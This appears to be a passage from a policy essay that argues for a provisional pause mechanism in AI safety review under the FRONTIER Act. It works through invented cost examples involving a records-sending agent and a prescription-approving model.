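Escalation would be more useful if it also covered problems short of an imminent catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, the Commerce Department would learn by day 30 whether the verifier considered the developer's response adequate. Congress could require the department to answer each adverse opinion within two weeks, with reasons, while leaving it free to disagree. This would give officials more work, and they might start to treat the answers as a formality if verifiers sent too many trivial findings.

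The strongest of these designs is a temporary pause that takes effect unless the decision-maker acts or gives reasons not to. Reviewers would identify a particular use of a model and explain why the safety case did not support it. The decision-maker would then have, say, three days to restrict that use or explain in writing why it should continue. If it did neither, the law would suspend the use for a limited time.

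The reviewers would still be close to a referral-only body, because the decision-maker could avoid the pause by giving reasons. If the reviewers could reject those reasons and impose the pause anyway, they would have the power to suspend. But when the decision-maker is the developer, it could send boilerplate and keep the model running. Its reasons should therefore go to a regulator that can overrule it.

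A pause also needs safeguards against mistakes, and the FRONTIER Act offers some useful ones. The Secretary would have to state in each order the conditions for ending it, and lift it once the developer met them. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Rules like these would have been useful in June, when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models.

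### One incident report and one safety case

Two invented examples from earlier sections show how much difference a pause can make. In the first, an agent misreads an address and sends 40 patients' medical records to the wrong clinic. If there is a 1% chance each day of a similar mistake, which would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a day. Stopping the agent and hiring people to do its work would cost $1,500 a day, so a pause is slightly better than doing nothing.

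But it is cheaper to pay a clerk $300 a day to confirm each address before the agent sends anything. This cuts the daily chance of a mistake to 0.05%, leaving an expected loss of $100 a day and a total cost of $400 a day.

Under pure referral, a sensible developer brings in the clerk immediately. The reviewers spend eight weeks finding out why the agent misread the address, and the developer answers two weeks later. Under the design with a pause, the same developer explains within three days that a clerk is now checking addresses, and the agent keeps running, so the outcome is the same. Only a developer that did nothing would face a pause, and stopping its agent for the remaining 67 days would save about $33,500.

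The second example is the model that approves repeat prescriptions. Its developer claims that fewer than one request in 10,000 will end in a dangerous approval, but has no evidence about patients who have just left hospital. Suppose the model handles 20,000 requests a day, 400 of them from these patients. If the claim is wrong for this group and one in 500 of their requests ends in a dangerous approval, that is an average of 0.8 dangerous approvals a day.

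| Day | Pure referral | With a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The reviewer finds the gap and continues the review | The reviewer finds the gap and refers it at once |
| 13 | The model still handles every request | The developer has given no reasons, so pharmacists take over the 400 requests |
| 56 | The reviewer sends the findings to the developer | The reviewer sends the findings, with results from the pharmacists |
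| 70 | The developer agrees to leave these patients to pharmacists | The developer agrees to leave these patients to pharmacists |
| Dangerous approvals by day 70, if the claim is wrong | 56 | About 10 |

Some of this difference comes from referring the gap early, which a reviewer can do without the power to pause. If the developer responded to an early warning within two weeks, on day 24, there would be about 19 dangerous approvals. The power to pause matters most when a developer ignores the warning or waits for the full review.

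If a pharmacist spends five minutes on each request, at $60 an hour, the pause costs $2,000 a day, or $114,000 over 57 days. The pause would prevent about 46 dangerous approvals if the claim is wrong and none if it is right. With a 20% chance that the claim is wrong, the expected number prevented is about nine, at roughly $12,500 each. That seems reasonable, since each mistake could put someone back in hospital.

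The reviewer can also use the pause to collect the missing evidence. The model could keep giving recommendations while the pharmacists made the decisions, so that the reviewer could compare the two. After four days the reviewer would have 1,600 comparisons. If the model had recommended nothing dangerous, a failure rate as high as one in 500 would be unlikely. Testing the developer's claim of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 comparisons, or 75 days.

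The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not cover this model. Separate wrong prescriptions could together injure more than 50 people, but the bill counts only the injuries from a single incident.
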